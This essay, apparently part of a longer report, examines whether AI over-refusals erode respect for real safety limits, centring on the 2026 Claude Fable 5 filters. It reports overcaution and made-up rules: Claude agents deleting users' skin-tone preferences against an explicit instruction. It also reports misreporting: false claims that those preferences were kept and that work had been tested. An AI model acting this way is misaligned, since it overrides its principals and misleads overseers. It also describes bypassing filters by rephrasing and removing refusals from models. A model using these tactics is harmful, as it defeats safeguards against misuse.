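Disrespect for one law probably spreads more easily to others in the same area of law. Nadler describes a 1988 telephone survey in which some people said a friend, neighbour or colleague had been made to pay more tax than they owed. These people thought the tax laws less fair and were more inclined to cheat in future. They had only heard about the injustice, much as people hear about other users' refusals. The survey can't show which came first, because someone already planning to cheat may be quicker to believe such stories.

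### The same notice for homework and weapons

Suppose a student asks how a virus enters a cell, and the system replies, "I can't help with this for safety reasons." Someone else asks how to make a virus spread more easily between people and gets the same reply. The two replies meet all the conditions for strong spillover because they come from the same source, give the same reason and don't indicate how serious the danger is. The student never sees the other request, so she learns only that "safety" covers a question from her textbook.

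People can judge how serious a law is from the penalty for breaking it. A driver who thinks the parking rules are absurd can see that the legal system treats parking violations as minor, because they lead to a ticket and serious crimes can lead to prison. An AI refusal gives users less information, because it withholds the answer whatever the reason.

If the student read in the notice that her question was probably harmless and that the filter makes many mistakes, she could think badly of the filter and still respect the limit. However, users who know that the filter is often wrong may also dismiss its correct blocks. Notices that graded refusals very precisely could also help an attacker by showing how close a request came to the line. Distinguishing only between "we never help with this" and "our filter may have misjudged this" would reveal much less.

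A shared notice could also help the weaker rule. If the student already respects the weapons limit, she may assume that the system had a good reason to block her question too. Mullen and Nadler's results are slight evidence of this effect, since none of the 28 students whose moral convictions the verdict had upheld kept a pen. But she would presumably stop assuming this if the same notice kept appearing on homework.

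### Why people choose less restricted models

Users can have several reasons for moving to a model with fewer restrictions, so these moves are ambiguous evidence of spillover. Some may find that the old system gets in the way of legitimate work, as Matt Brown, the security consultant with the propane monitor, did. Others may resent being told no, which is closer to reactance. Still others may have decided that the company's safety rules are nonsense, and only this reason clearly reflects a loss of trust in the limits. People also choose open-weight models for privacy, cost or the freedom to modify them, and these reasons need not involve refusals.

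Asking people why they switched may not show which of these reasons applies. Almost all of Nadler's students said the first part of the experiment could not have affected their answers in the second, even though the two groups answered differently. Users may be just as unaware of how a run of silly refusals has changed their view of other limits. Surveying them about an unrelated restriction would reveal more, but the survey would have to begin before anyone switched, because those who already thought little of safety rules may be the first to leave.

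## Publicised refusals and the Claude Fable 5 biology filters

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that diverted almost every biology question to a weaker model. Users complained in the summer of 2026, and screenshots of the results circulated for weeks. These users were asking their own questions, whereas participants in most experiments on refusals asked somebody else's and had nothing at stake. The filter's behaviour and the public reaction are well documented, but there is very little evidence about whether the episode changed anyone's opinion of the limit on biological weapons.

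### The launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic promised in its launch announcement to tell users whenever this happened, though Fable 5 also had an undisclosed limit on AI research.

Anthropic reported on launch day that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but this figure is easy to misread. A conversation with 50 requests counts once whether the classifiers flagged one of them or all 50, and the figure combines all subjects. The data must also have come mainly from early-access customers, who may have asked about biology less often than the public did.

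The figure also doesn't show how many people encountered the filters. If the true rate was 4% of sessions and flags were spread evenly across users, a user would have had a 56% chance of encountering at least one within 20 sessions (1 − 0.96²⁰) and a 98% chance within 100. If the flags were all concentrated on the same people, 4% of users would have encountered one in every session and the rest never. The actual distribution was presumably closer to the second case, since most people rarely ask about biology or chemistry.

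### What users found

Users complained at once, and some said that basic questions about cancer had triggered the safeguards. A Business Insider reporter tested this by asking, among other things, how misinformation about cancer spreads online and what types of cancer there are (*Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity*, 2026). Claude switched to Opus 4.8, announced the change and then answered. According to Silicon Canals, tests by Business Insider and The Verge found that the filter also caught "What are mitochondria" and questions about mRNA vaccines and prions. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the filter was triggered by practically the first message of new coding sessions.

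Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 altogether after a US government export-control order on 12 June. Fortune (2026) cites media reports that researchers at Amazon had obtained information about software vulnerabilities from Fable only by rephrasing a question. If those reports are right, the model was diverting questions about mitochondria in the same week that it provided material its cybersecurity filter was meant to withhold. Different classifiers handled the two subjects, but a user who heard both stories had some reason to doubt that the safeguards worked well.

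When Fable 5 returned at the start of July, users again posted screenshots of its refusals. NDTV Profit (2026) describes blocked questions about how a caterpillar turns into a butterfly, about mitochondria, and about the top ten unanswered questions in cancer research. Derya Unutmaz, a doctor, wrote that he had had enough of the "nonsense safeguards" and would waste no more time on the model. Other users threatened to cancel their subscriptions.

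Many of these blocks were milder than outright refusals. The user who asked about mitochondria got a basic answer along with the notice. In Anthropic's own apps, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a weaker model automatically took over flagged prompts. That model, Opus 4.8, can explain a caterpillar about as well as Fable can, so people who asked school questions lost very little. They were probably angry about the flag itself, or about asking for the best model and getting another.

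The July notice also had several features that made refusals more acceptable in experiments. It gave a reason, stated that the safeguards were intentionally broad and might flag safe work, and usually came with an answer. People still complained, but a curter notice might well have annoyed more people.

### Why Anthropic accepted the mistakes

Earlier Claude models had a classifier that blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic decided that this might no longer be enough, because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. It did better than specialised protein software, without any training for the task. Someone could use the same skill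 to design a dangerous virus.

In its August post on the biology safeguards, Anthropic argues that the purpose of a request is often unclear. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. An attacker can disguise a weapons project as similar research, and a state weapons programme has experts who could make the disguise convincing. A filter that checked only for openly dangerous questions would miss these disguised requests.

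Building a classifier that could separate these cases well would have taken weeks or months longer. Anthropic chose to release the model with almost all biology requests diverted rather than keep it from everyone until the classifier was ready. People in other fields got the new model immediately, biologists could still use Opus, and the company thought misuse could be catastrophic.

One can write this reasoning as a rule. Divert a type of request when

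p × C > (1 − p) × c

Here p is the chance that a better answer to such a request contributes to an attack, C is the harm from the attack, and c is the cost of diverting a harmless request. If, for illustration, C is $100 billion and c is one dollar of somebody's time, diverting is worthwhile whenever p is above about one in 100 billion. Even a remote suspicion about a virology question would then justify diverting it.

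The rule does not justify diverting a question about mitochondria. The answer is in school textbooks and brings nobody closer to a weapon, so p is practically zero. Anthropic diverted such questions because it did not yet have a classifier it trusted to tell them from dangerous ones. That is a reasonable excuse for a temporary filter, but it gets weaker the longer the filter stays in place.

Anthropic counts frustration and lost scientific benefits among the downsides, but doesn't discuss whether mistaken blocks might also make people think less of the limit on weapons. If they do, c includes a small loss of support for the safeguard as well as the lost time. Because C is so large, this might not change the decision about virology, but it would strengthen the case for fixing the silliest blocks first, since those protect nobody.

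Critics can also question whether delay was the only alternative. Anthropic planned to give some biomedical researchers access without the biology safeguards in the weeks after launch, and it could have waited to launch until that programme was ready. This would have spared some of the professionals from refusals, but not the person who asked about caterpillars.

### The revisions

Anthropic sorts biology requests into four groups: clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for both good and bad purposes), very likely harmless, and clearly harmless. It always meant to block the first two. It also blocks very likely harmless requests as a safety margin, because a classifier set to block only the first two groups would sometimes let dual-use requests through. At launch, the filter blocked nearly all of the very likely harmless group.

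A developer can shrink the margin by making the classifier less sensitive, but dangerous requests then get through more often. Anthropic says it instead made the classifier better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. The classifier learns from a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow. Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier. It released the new version on 7 August.

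| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with most biology and chemistry diverted | All safeguards together trigger in under 5% of sessions |
| 7 August | Anthropic replaces the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in the company's testing |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |

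The September figure comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, which also repeats the 85% figure for biology. Both figures include correct interventions as well as mistaken ones.

Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use requests. If that is right, nearly all of the 85% of biology fallbacks that disappeared in its test traffic had been for requests the company was willing to answer. The large majority of the biology fallbacks in that traffic had therefore been unnecessary by Anthropic's own later standard, and the people posting screenshots were mostly right about the filter. Anthropic did not publish how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

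The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as patients trying to understand lab results, and health professionals with clinical questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. Its Life Sciences Verification Program is meant for professional researchers. It gives those who qualify access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards, so they have an approved alternative to evading the filter.

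### How publicity selects the worst cases

Publicity favours absurd refusals at every stage. An attacker whose request is correctly blocked has no reason to post it. A biologist whose borderline question is blocked may grumble to colleagues, but the joke would take a paragraph to explain. Everyone understands a blocked question about caterpillars. This invented example shows how far the posts can drift from the blocks behind them:

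| Kind of block | Number of blocks | Share that users post | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or borderline | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 |
| Ordinary mistake | 4,900 | 1 in 350 | 14 |
| Absurd mistake | 100 | 1 in 4 | 25 |

Absurd mistakes make up 1% of the blocks but more than 60% of the posts. Other users then share the funniest posts, and reporters pick from those. Business Insider's test also started with questions users had complained about, which is a sensible way to check the complaints but a poor way to measure how often the filter blocks questions.

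Selection bias explains less in this case than it usually would. At launch Fable diverted almost all biology requests, so the screenshots about mitochondria fairly represented how it treated the subject. But they were misleading about other tasks, such as help with a spreadsheet, where users had little reason to expect a block.

Jokes about the original filter also continued after Anthropic loosened it. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, wrote on the day of the August revision that the over-blocking had become a running joke, and quoted a quip that Fable "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Someone who sees an old screenshot in October can't easily tell which version of the classifier produced it. Errors also spread, as when Silicon Canals misquoted the launch announcement as saying that the safeguards triggered in more than 95% of sessions,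 the reverse of the real figure.

News coverage of these refusals reaches people who have never been refused anything, including people who have never used Claude. As the earlier screenshot calculation showed, a few viral examples should hardly change their view of how often the system makes mistakes, but those examples may be all they know about AI safety filters. Some of the people spreading the examples also had a product to promote. An X account called HealthRanger said that Fable was "totally nerfed" and directed readers to a free AI engine that would answer questions about vaccines and "natural cures".

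### Llama 2 in 2023

Users mocked Meta's Llama 2 in much the same way three years earlier. Zhong's *Llama 2 went on a rampage about political correctness* describes Reddit posts in which the model refused to write a story with a sad ending or a song telling a girlfriend she was beautiful. It reportedly called a request to rename files to end in .mp4 "harmful and unethical".

The same collection of complaints included a refusal to list the ingredients of methamphetamine. Many people would call that restriction reasonable, yet it appeared alongside the love song as another example of an overcautious model. Spillover would look roughly like this in public, but people may simply have collected refusals without sorting them.

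Two developers quoted in the article took different positions. Dwayne Charrington objected to over-refusals but accepted the genuine restriction, writing that he did not want a model that terrorists could use to make bombs, only one that didn't assume he was a criminal. Eric Hartford argued that wanting to know how to build a bomb out of curiosity is very different from building one, and he published methods for removing refusals from models. His view comes much closer to rejecting the restriction itself, but he argued from a general principle about knowledge and tools, and the article contains no evidence that over-refusals led him to that view.

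Attitudes like Hartford's matter more for a model like Llama 2, because people could download and retrain it. Someone who removes its refusals to get rid of the silly ones about file names will probably remove the useful ones too. A Fable user who thinks the filter is ridiculous still can't switch it off.

### The same request, refused and then answered

Some complaints in 2026 had nothing to do with biology or classifiers. Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), published on 11 July, describes Claude Sonnet 5 refusing to help plan a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on some religious claims. Sonnet 5 still refused after the writer explained that it was fiction, but it went along with the story when given the same prompts in a new conversation.

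A language model's replies are partly random, so it can refuse a borderline request once and accept it the next time. To the user, this looks as if the rule isn't really enforced. Someone who has seen a refusal disappear in a new chat will reasonably try a new chat after the next refusal, even when that refusal is correct.

The author suspected that Anthropic had tightened its guardrails to satisfy the government after the June order. The article gives no evidence for this beyond the timing, but it shows how users guess at a motive when they can't see the reason for a block. The author accepted that Claude had safety protocols to prevent harm, but objected to their being applied to fiction and debate. When the author later tried to trigger the guardrails in about half a dozen chats, Claude put up real resistance in only one.

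Android Authority also asked readers whether they had noticed Claude pushing back harder, and 631 people voted. The voters had opened an article about Claude getting worse and chosen to answer, so the poll can't show how common the problem was among users generally. The author concedes that many people use Claude every day without running into it.

### What customers did

NDTV Profit reports complaints and threats to cancel, but not how many people cancelled. People can also be annoyed by the filters and still be impressed by the model. In the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi called the classifiers "the elephant in the room" but also judged Fable to be obviously the best model.

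The most direct commercial evidence is a single remark to Axios by Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between different AI models. He said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safety interventions. But people who use a routing service have already decided not to depend on one developer, and Perla's business benefits when they want that independence. He gave no figures for how much they changed their use of Claude.

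Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly over the same months. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% to 47%. Growth of 47% in three months makes a mass departure of customers over the filters unlikely, although the slowdown did coincide with Fable 5's first full quarter, after only a few days of availability in the second.

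Revenue growth may also have slowed for several other reasons. Anthropic says price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Without them, growth would have been about 52%, so they explain only a small part of the slowdown. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* suggests Fable's data-retention rules, dislike of recent Opus models, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra and possibly a seasonal dip. It doesn't list the biology filters, although refusals may have been one reason people disliked Opus.

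Spending by large customers shows no sign of a boycott either. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 950 a year earlier. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before. These figures cover a whole year, so they could easily hide a one-month drop in spending by biologists, who are probably a small share of Anthropic's business.

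Open models handled more than half of text traffic on Vercel, a platform for building software, in August, up from 13% in April, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Open models are often much cheaper, which is enough to explain why someone would use them for bulk work and keep paying for Claude on harder tasks. Vercel's figures don't show how many users switched because of refusals rather than price.

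### Belief in the weapons limit

No one appears to have measured whether the Fable episode changed people's belief in the limit on biological weapons. The reports contain no survey of whether users think AI companies should withhold help with dangerous pathogens, let alone one conducted both before and after the launch. There is also no published count of blocked users who tried to get around the filter. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, so it may be able to produce one.

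An anonymous biologist in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* expresses the clearest public distrust of the limit's justification. The biologist argues that Anthropic makes strong claims about biological risk while showing little evidence of competence in biology, and fears that those claims will lead to harsh regulation of the whole field. The essay cites blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework as a warning of what such regulation could look like.

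This is close to what the erosion argument predicts, that someone who sees absurd blocks will doubt the people who set them and oppose rules based on their judgement. But it is one person's case, and the essay begins with a broader disagreement about whether governments should regulate dual-use technology at all. The blocks may have created the distrust, or they may have given someone who was already sceptical a good example.

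The August revision was a missed chance to test whether over-refusals reduce support for limits on help with pathogens. People with everyday health questions suddenly met far fewer fallbacks, while professional virologists continued to meet them. Researchers could have surveyed both groups about those limits in July and again in September. If support had recovered only among people with everyday questions, that would have been evidence that over-refusals had been holding it down.

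## Hidden limits as the alternative to visible refusals

If visible refusals turn people against an AI system's limits, a developer could hide the limits so that users don't notice them and complain. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 with a safeguard on AI research in Fable 5. It abandoned the approach within two days, after critics accused it of secret sabotage, a more serious charge than the clumsiness people saw in the biology filters.

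### The safeguard on AI research

The hidden safeguard appeared in Fable 5's 319-page system card but not among the classifiers in the launch announcement. It covered requests about frontier AI development, such as building software to train a large model across many machines, or designing AI chips. When the safeguard triggered, Fable still answered, but less well, and the user saw no notice. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original wording, which Anthropic has since removed from the card.

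The card listed three ways of weakening an answer. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activations to shift its behaviour. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small number of the model's weights. According to Anthropic's revised card, early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, which would look to a user like any other bad answer.

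Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to at least 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). They probably sent more than average, which would lower the share, but they could still have encountered the limit routinely.

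Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, so the safeguard protected Anthropic's business as well as, possibly, the public. People might forgive a hidden limit on biological or chemical weapons more readily than one on competitors, so this safeguard is a poor stand-in for limits on weapons.

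### The reaction

Criticism began within hours of the launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it came from open-source researchers, who often criticise Anthropic, and from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, said the policy made Anthropic look "anti-science, and therefore anti-progress and anti-safety". Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the idea of a model that helps with Alzheimer's research but becomes "a bit dumb" about the AI part.

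Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, made the comment closest to the argument about trust. He wrote that the policy "massively and profoundly raises the status of the argument" that AI safety is hype to justify monopolies. Ball was describing spillover, in which one safeguard could discredit the case for safeguards in general. He did not say that he had come to believe the argument himself, and nobody surveyed the public to see whether others had.

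Critics were also angry about both the secrecy and the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else. That objection would apply equally to a visible limit. Will Brown of the AI startup Prime Intellect made a similar complaint in WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, but he also objected to the secrecy. Developers would not have known whether they were breaking Anthropic's rules, and outside firms that test models for safety could have measured a weakened one.

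### Why Anthropic hid it

On 10 June Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. Its developer account said that visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust, which takes time. It said hidden ones can target a narrower set of requests, which let Anthropic launch quickly with very few false positives (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

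The reasoning about probing is sound but limited. An attacker who sees a visible block knows that the attempt failed and can reword the request until the notice disappears. Suppose each rewording has a 5% chance of getting past the classifier. After 20 attempts, he has a 64% chance of at least one success, and he knows which attempt worked. To cut that chance to 5%, the developer would have to reduce the classifier's miss rate from 5% to about 0.26%, which usually means flagging many more borderline requests, most of them harmless. With a hidden limit, the attacker gets 20 answers and no indication of which ones have been weakened.

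How much a hidden limit helps depends on who the attacker is. A rival AI company can run the code it receives, time it, and compare the results with those from other models. Hiding the limit would slow such a company down, but it would work best against people who can't run these checks, and they are less likely to be building a frontier model.

The low false-positive rate is also harder to verify when the limit is hidden. Users can't report mistakes they don't notice, so Anthropic would have had to find them by examining traffic, and outsiders would have had to trust the rate it reported.

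Each hidden mistake can also waste more of a user's time. In a hypothetical case, a developer loses five minutes when she switches models after a visible block, but an eight-hour working day when she builds on an answer that was secretly weakened. One hidden mistake then wastes as much time as 96 visible ones, so the hidden safeguard would save users time overall only if it made fewer than 1/96 as many mistakes.

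Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. Requests that the safeguard flagged would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged biology and cybersecurity requests already did. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction. The revision made the limit visible to users, who would probably run into it more often.

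### The accusations in November

People were using the word "sabotage" again in late November, after several days of posts from developers who believed Claude was damaging their machine-learning projects. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes two of the best-known cases.

Astropulse, an artist who makes models for generating pixel art, compared a model he built with Claude's help to one he built with Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Claude's version still produced broken images after 24,000 training steps, while Neon's produced clean ones after 4,000. He said Claude had ignored explicit instructions and built something different from what it described, although the tests passed. But he compared only one model from each system, so a single bad design decision could account for the gap. He also ran the comparison after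 reading other people's claims of sabotage.

Jake Kozloski, who runs the matchmaking company Keeper, had more detailed evidence. He first asked Neon to check whether Claude had sabotaged Keeper's code, and Neon concluded that it had. The question was leading, so the audit proves little by itself. Kozloski then published a timeline, summarised by Neon, that his engineer had assembled from Claude's work logs, Slack messages and the code's history.

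According to the timeline, Keeper's machine-learning lead told Claude on 20 October to keep every member preference about looks unless it hurt accuracy. Claude agreed. Within two hours, one of its helper agents had set ethnicity aside as a "protected trait" and another had added skin tone. Two days later, Claude told an engineer that the skin-tone preferences would stay. Its review agent then recommended leaving the decision to a human, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway. In November, Claude drafted a message saying that every preference was included, and a different agent adopted the rule for a new task.

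Keeper says about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences. Someone who asked for "light skin and blue eyes" lost the preference for blue eyes as well. The same rule discarded preferences for features the matching model did not track, such as freckles, so it looks more like careless programming than ideology.

### Anthropic's explanation

Infobae's *“Claude no sabotea el trabajo”, asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Edwin Arbus, who works on product and community communication at Anthropic, denied that the company had trained Claude to sabotage anyone's work. He attributed some of the complaints to overcaution, saying that during a long task Claude can make up extra rules for itself and keep following them after they stop being useful. He said Anthropic had seen this in Fable 5, Opus 5.5 and its own internal work, and was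 working on a fix.

Overcaution fits much of Keeper's timeline. A helper agent invented a rule nobody had asked for, and the rule stayed in place despite a direct instruction to the contrary. Overcaution doesn't explain why Claude told people that the preferences were still there, but false progress reports also occur in cases where sabotage is an unlikely motive. Anthropic's June system card describes Mythos 5 claiming to have tested some work end to end when it had not, and reporting that a software release was healthy without checking properly.

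If Arbus is right, Keeper still encountered a hidden limit, even if no one at Anthropic decided to hide it, because a restriction altered the work without the knowledge of the people responsible for that work. One user's reply to Astropulse, that this was "worse than saying no", applies whether or not the change was deliberate. An engineer who gets a refusal can do the job another way, but Keeper's staff had to reconstruct a month of logs.

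As a temporary remedy, Anthropic suggests asking Claude to review the rules it has set for itself and drop the unnecessary ones. This could help a user who already suspects a problem, but only if Claude reports its rules accurately, which it didn't do in Keeper's case.

Fable 5.2 added another reason for suspicion, because Anthropic deliberately held back gains during training in some skills that could speed up AI development. These include optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips and improving the design of language models. According to Help Net Security, the company says this leaves Fable 5.2 roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those areas and doesn't affect related abilities such as agentic coding. Zvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the evaluation group METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

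As with the June safeguard, users get no notice when this limit affects an answer. But the June safeguard identified certain requests and made Fable answer them less well than it could, whereas the limit in Fable 5.2 isn't triggered by particular requests. Every user gets the same model, which is less good at some things than it might have been.

### Whether the June safeguard made errors look deliberate

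Anthropic's hidden limit may have taught people to see sabotage in ordinary mistakes. The timing fits, and Arbus had to concede the June episode while denying the new accusations. But outdated reporting could also explain some of the suspicion. On 27 November, the day Kozloski posted his claims, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Restricts Claude Fable 5 on Frontier AI Development Tasks* described the hidden safeguard as though it were still in force, more than five months after Anthropic had withdrawn it. A reader of that article would have had good reason to distrust a disappointing answer about AI research.

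But users suspected developers of deliberately weakening their models well before June 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* describes a wave of complaints about Claude in late August and September 2025, when some users thought Anthropic was throttling its models. Anthropic found two bugs and said it never intentionally degraded quality "as a result of demand or other factors". In 2023, users had accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 dumber, which OpenAI also denied. The hidden safeguard therefore can't have created this suspicion, though it may have made it stronger or more common.

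The safeguard weakened Anthropic's denials that it degraded its models on purpose. In 2025 the company could make that denial without exception. By November 2026 it had to add an exception for the first two days of Fable 5, which anyone who doubted the denial could cite.

How reasonable it was for a user to suspect the hidden safeguard after a bad answer depended on how often it affected her organisation's requests. Suppose ordinary errors spoil 5% of answers and the safeguard spoiled every answer it touched. Anthropic estimated that it affected 0.03% of traffic, so while it was active, a bad answer to a randomly chosen request had only about a 0.6% chance of being deliberate. In an organisation where it affected 30% of requests, the chance was about 90%. Users could not tell which figure applied to them, so people building small image models could reasonably worry about a safeguard aimed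 at someone else.

The June safeguard can't have caused Keeper's problem. Anthropic withdrew it four months before the rule about ethnicity appeared, and the code change lists Opus 5.5 as a co-author, not Fable. The training limits in Fable 5.2 don't explain it either, since that model didn't come out until November. The cause of Astropulse's broken images is less clear, but a pixel-art model is very different from the chip code and language-model designs that Anthropic says it targeted.

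Some users acted on their suspicions. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, says that the entrepreneur Pietro Schirano built a tool called DoNotSabotage to stop tasks from reaching Claude. Schirano also complained that Claude, when confronted, called the problems mistakes without explaining them properly. Drew Breunig, who founded the company Cmpnd, pointed out that a chatbot's apology isn't evidence, because a chatbot may accept blame even for a justified decision. Schirano's rejection of Claude doesn't show what he thinks of limits on weapons.

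### ChatGPT's model switching

OpenAI had a similar dispute in September 2025. Early that month, it announced that ChatGPT would begin sending some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model that it thought would handle them better. In late September, people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed that some replies were coming from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on X that the system switched models for individual messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

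This was less secretive than Anthropic's safeguard, since OpenAI had announced the policy and users could check for a switch by asking. But users would only think to ask if they already suspected one. Many complained that they had picked one model, often as paying customers, and received another without being told.

The complaints can't be attributed to the missing notice alone. Many of these users were strongly attached to GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed in August and then restored for subscribers after protests. A clear announcement in the middle of a conversation might have upset them nearly as much. The episode does suggest that regular users can notice a change of model from the tone of its answers, though a slightly worse answer from the same model would be harder to spot.

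### What users can know and check

The designs differ in what they reveal at the moment a limit applies, and in what a user can do to find out more.

| Design | What the user knows at the time | What the user can check | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright refusal | The system has withheld an answer | Whether a reworded question or another system gets one | Whether the request was dangerous |
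| Announced fallback | Another model has answered | Whether that answer is good enough | How much better the first model's answer would have been |
| Partial answer that states what is missing | The subject of the missing part | Whether another source supplies it | Whether the omission was necessary |
| Partial answer that doesn't | Only what the answer contains | Whether other sources say more | Whether the system withheld the rest or didn't know it |
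| Silent weakening | Nothing | Whether results are worse over many comparable tasks | Whether any particular answer is the system's best |

An outright refusal irritates users more than the alternatives but makes them doubt the system's other answers the least. If users know that the system discloses when it withholds something, they can take its other answers as real attempts. If it silently weakens some answers, users lose that assurance about all of them, including the vast majority that the limit never affects. The higher ratings that people gave vague partial answers in experiments don't reflect this loss, because participants had no reason to wonder what was missing.

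An announced fallback to a weaker model seems the best compromise when that model can do the job, because the user gets an answer and knows which model produced it. The fallback is less useful for work that needs the stronger model, and frequent notices can still make the limits look absurd, as the biology filters did.

Even an announced fallback to another model can still be hidden from the person asking. Anthropic's own apps show the user which model answered. When an outside developer builds a product on Claude, Anthropic by default blocks a flagged request and sends the developer a reason. The developer can instead choose to have another Claude model answer automatically. The data returned with the answer then includes the change, but the developer's customers see it only if the developer shows it to them.

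## What is known about overclassification and respect for secrets

Overclassification means marking government information secret when its release would do no harm, or classifying it at a higher level than it needs. In the United States, officials, judges and campaigners have argued for 70 years that it leads people to disregard real secrets, a concern similar to the worry that over-refusals discredit genuine AI restrictions. They have shown convincingly that overclassification exists, but their evidence that it reduces respect for secrets is mostly informed opinion.

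### How classification works

Most classification rules come from the president rather than Congress. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which monitors the system, still reported under President Obama's 2009 order in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

Goitein (2023), who works on government secrecy at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, explained the classification system to a Senate committee in *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein*. In 2021, 1,491 officials had the authority to decide that information should be secret in the first place. These officials mark it Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave.

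More than 4 million people hold security clearances, and any of them who uses secret information in a new document has to carry over the original marking. In fiscal year 2017, they did this nearly 50 million times, while officials made more than 50,000 original decisions to classify.

The official who classifies something also sets a date for its release, normally within 10 years and at most 25. In practice, agencies rarely review a document before 25 years have passed unless somebody asks for it. Under the order, documents are then supposed to become public automatically, but agencies review them first and release only about half. Some of the rest stay secret for 50 years or more.

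The penalties push officials towards secrecy. The Brennan Center for Justice points out that someone who gives classified information to the media can be prosecuted under the Espionage Act, even if an agency wrongly classified it to hide misconduct. The president's order allows agencies to punish people for classifying too much, but Goitein found no sign that anyone had ever lost a job or the authority to classify for that reason.

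### Stewart's argument

In 1971 the Nixon administration asked the Supreme Court to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The court refused. Justice Potter Stewart, who agreed with the majority, wrote that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified", and that the system is then "disregarded by the cynical or the careless".

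A cynical official no longer believes that a secrecy stamp means anything, while a careless one may still believe that it does but has stopped paying attention, perhaps because there are so many stamps. Either can expose a real secret, but only the cynical official has clearly lost respect for the classification system.

Stewart was reasoning about human nature and offered no data on how officials behaved. The case produced good evidence of overclassification. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's side, later wrote that he had reviewed the items agencies wanted to protect and quickly decided that most posed no serious threat. But the leak is poor evidence of lost respect for secrets. Daniel Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to the press because he thought the government had misled the public about the war, and a person can believe that and still take other secrets seriously.

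### The Coolidge Committee

The Defense Department's Committee on Classified Information, usually called the Coolidge Committee after its chairman, Charles Coolidge, had made the same argument 15 years earlier, in 1956. According to *Appendix G* of a later commission's report, the secretary of defense created the committee to prevent leaks, and it spent three months reviewing the department's practices.

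The committee relied on conversations with about fifty people, including security staff, military leaders and journalists. It concluded that the volume of classified paper had produced a "casual attitude toward classified information, at least on the part of many". It argued that when officials classify too much, people lose respect for the system and find it unreasonable to follow the procedures exactly. It compared this to Prohibition, which failed because too few people accepted the rules as necessary.

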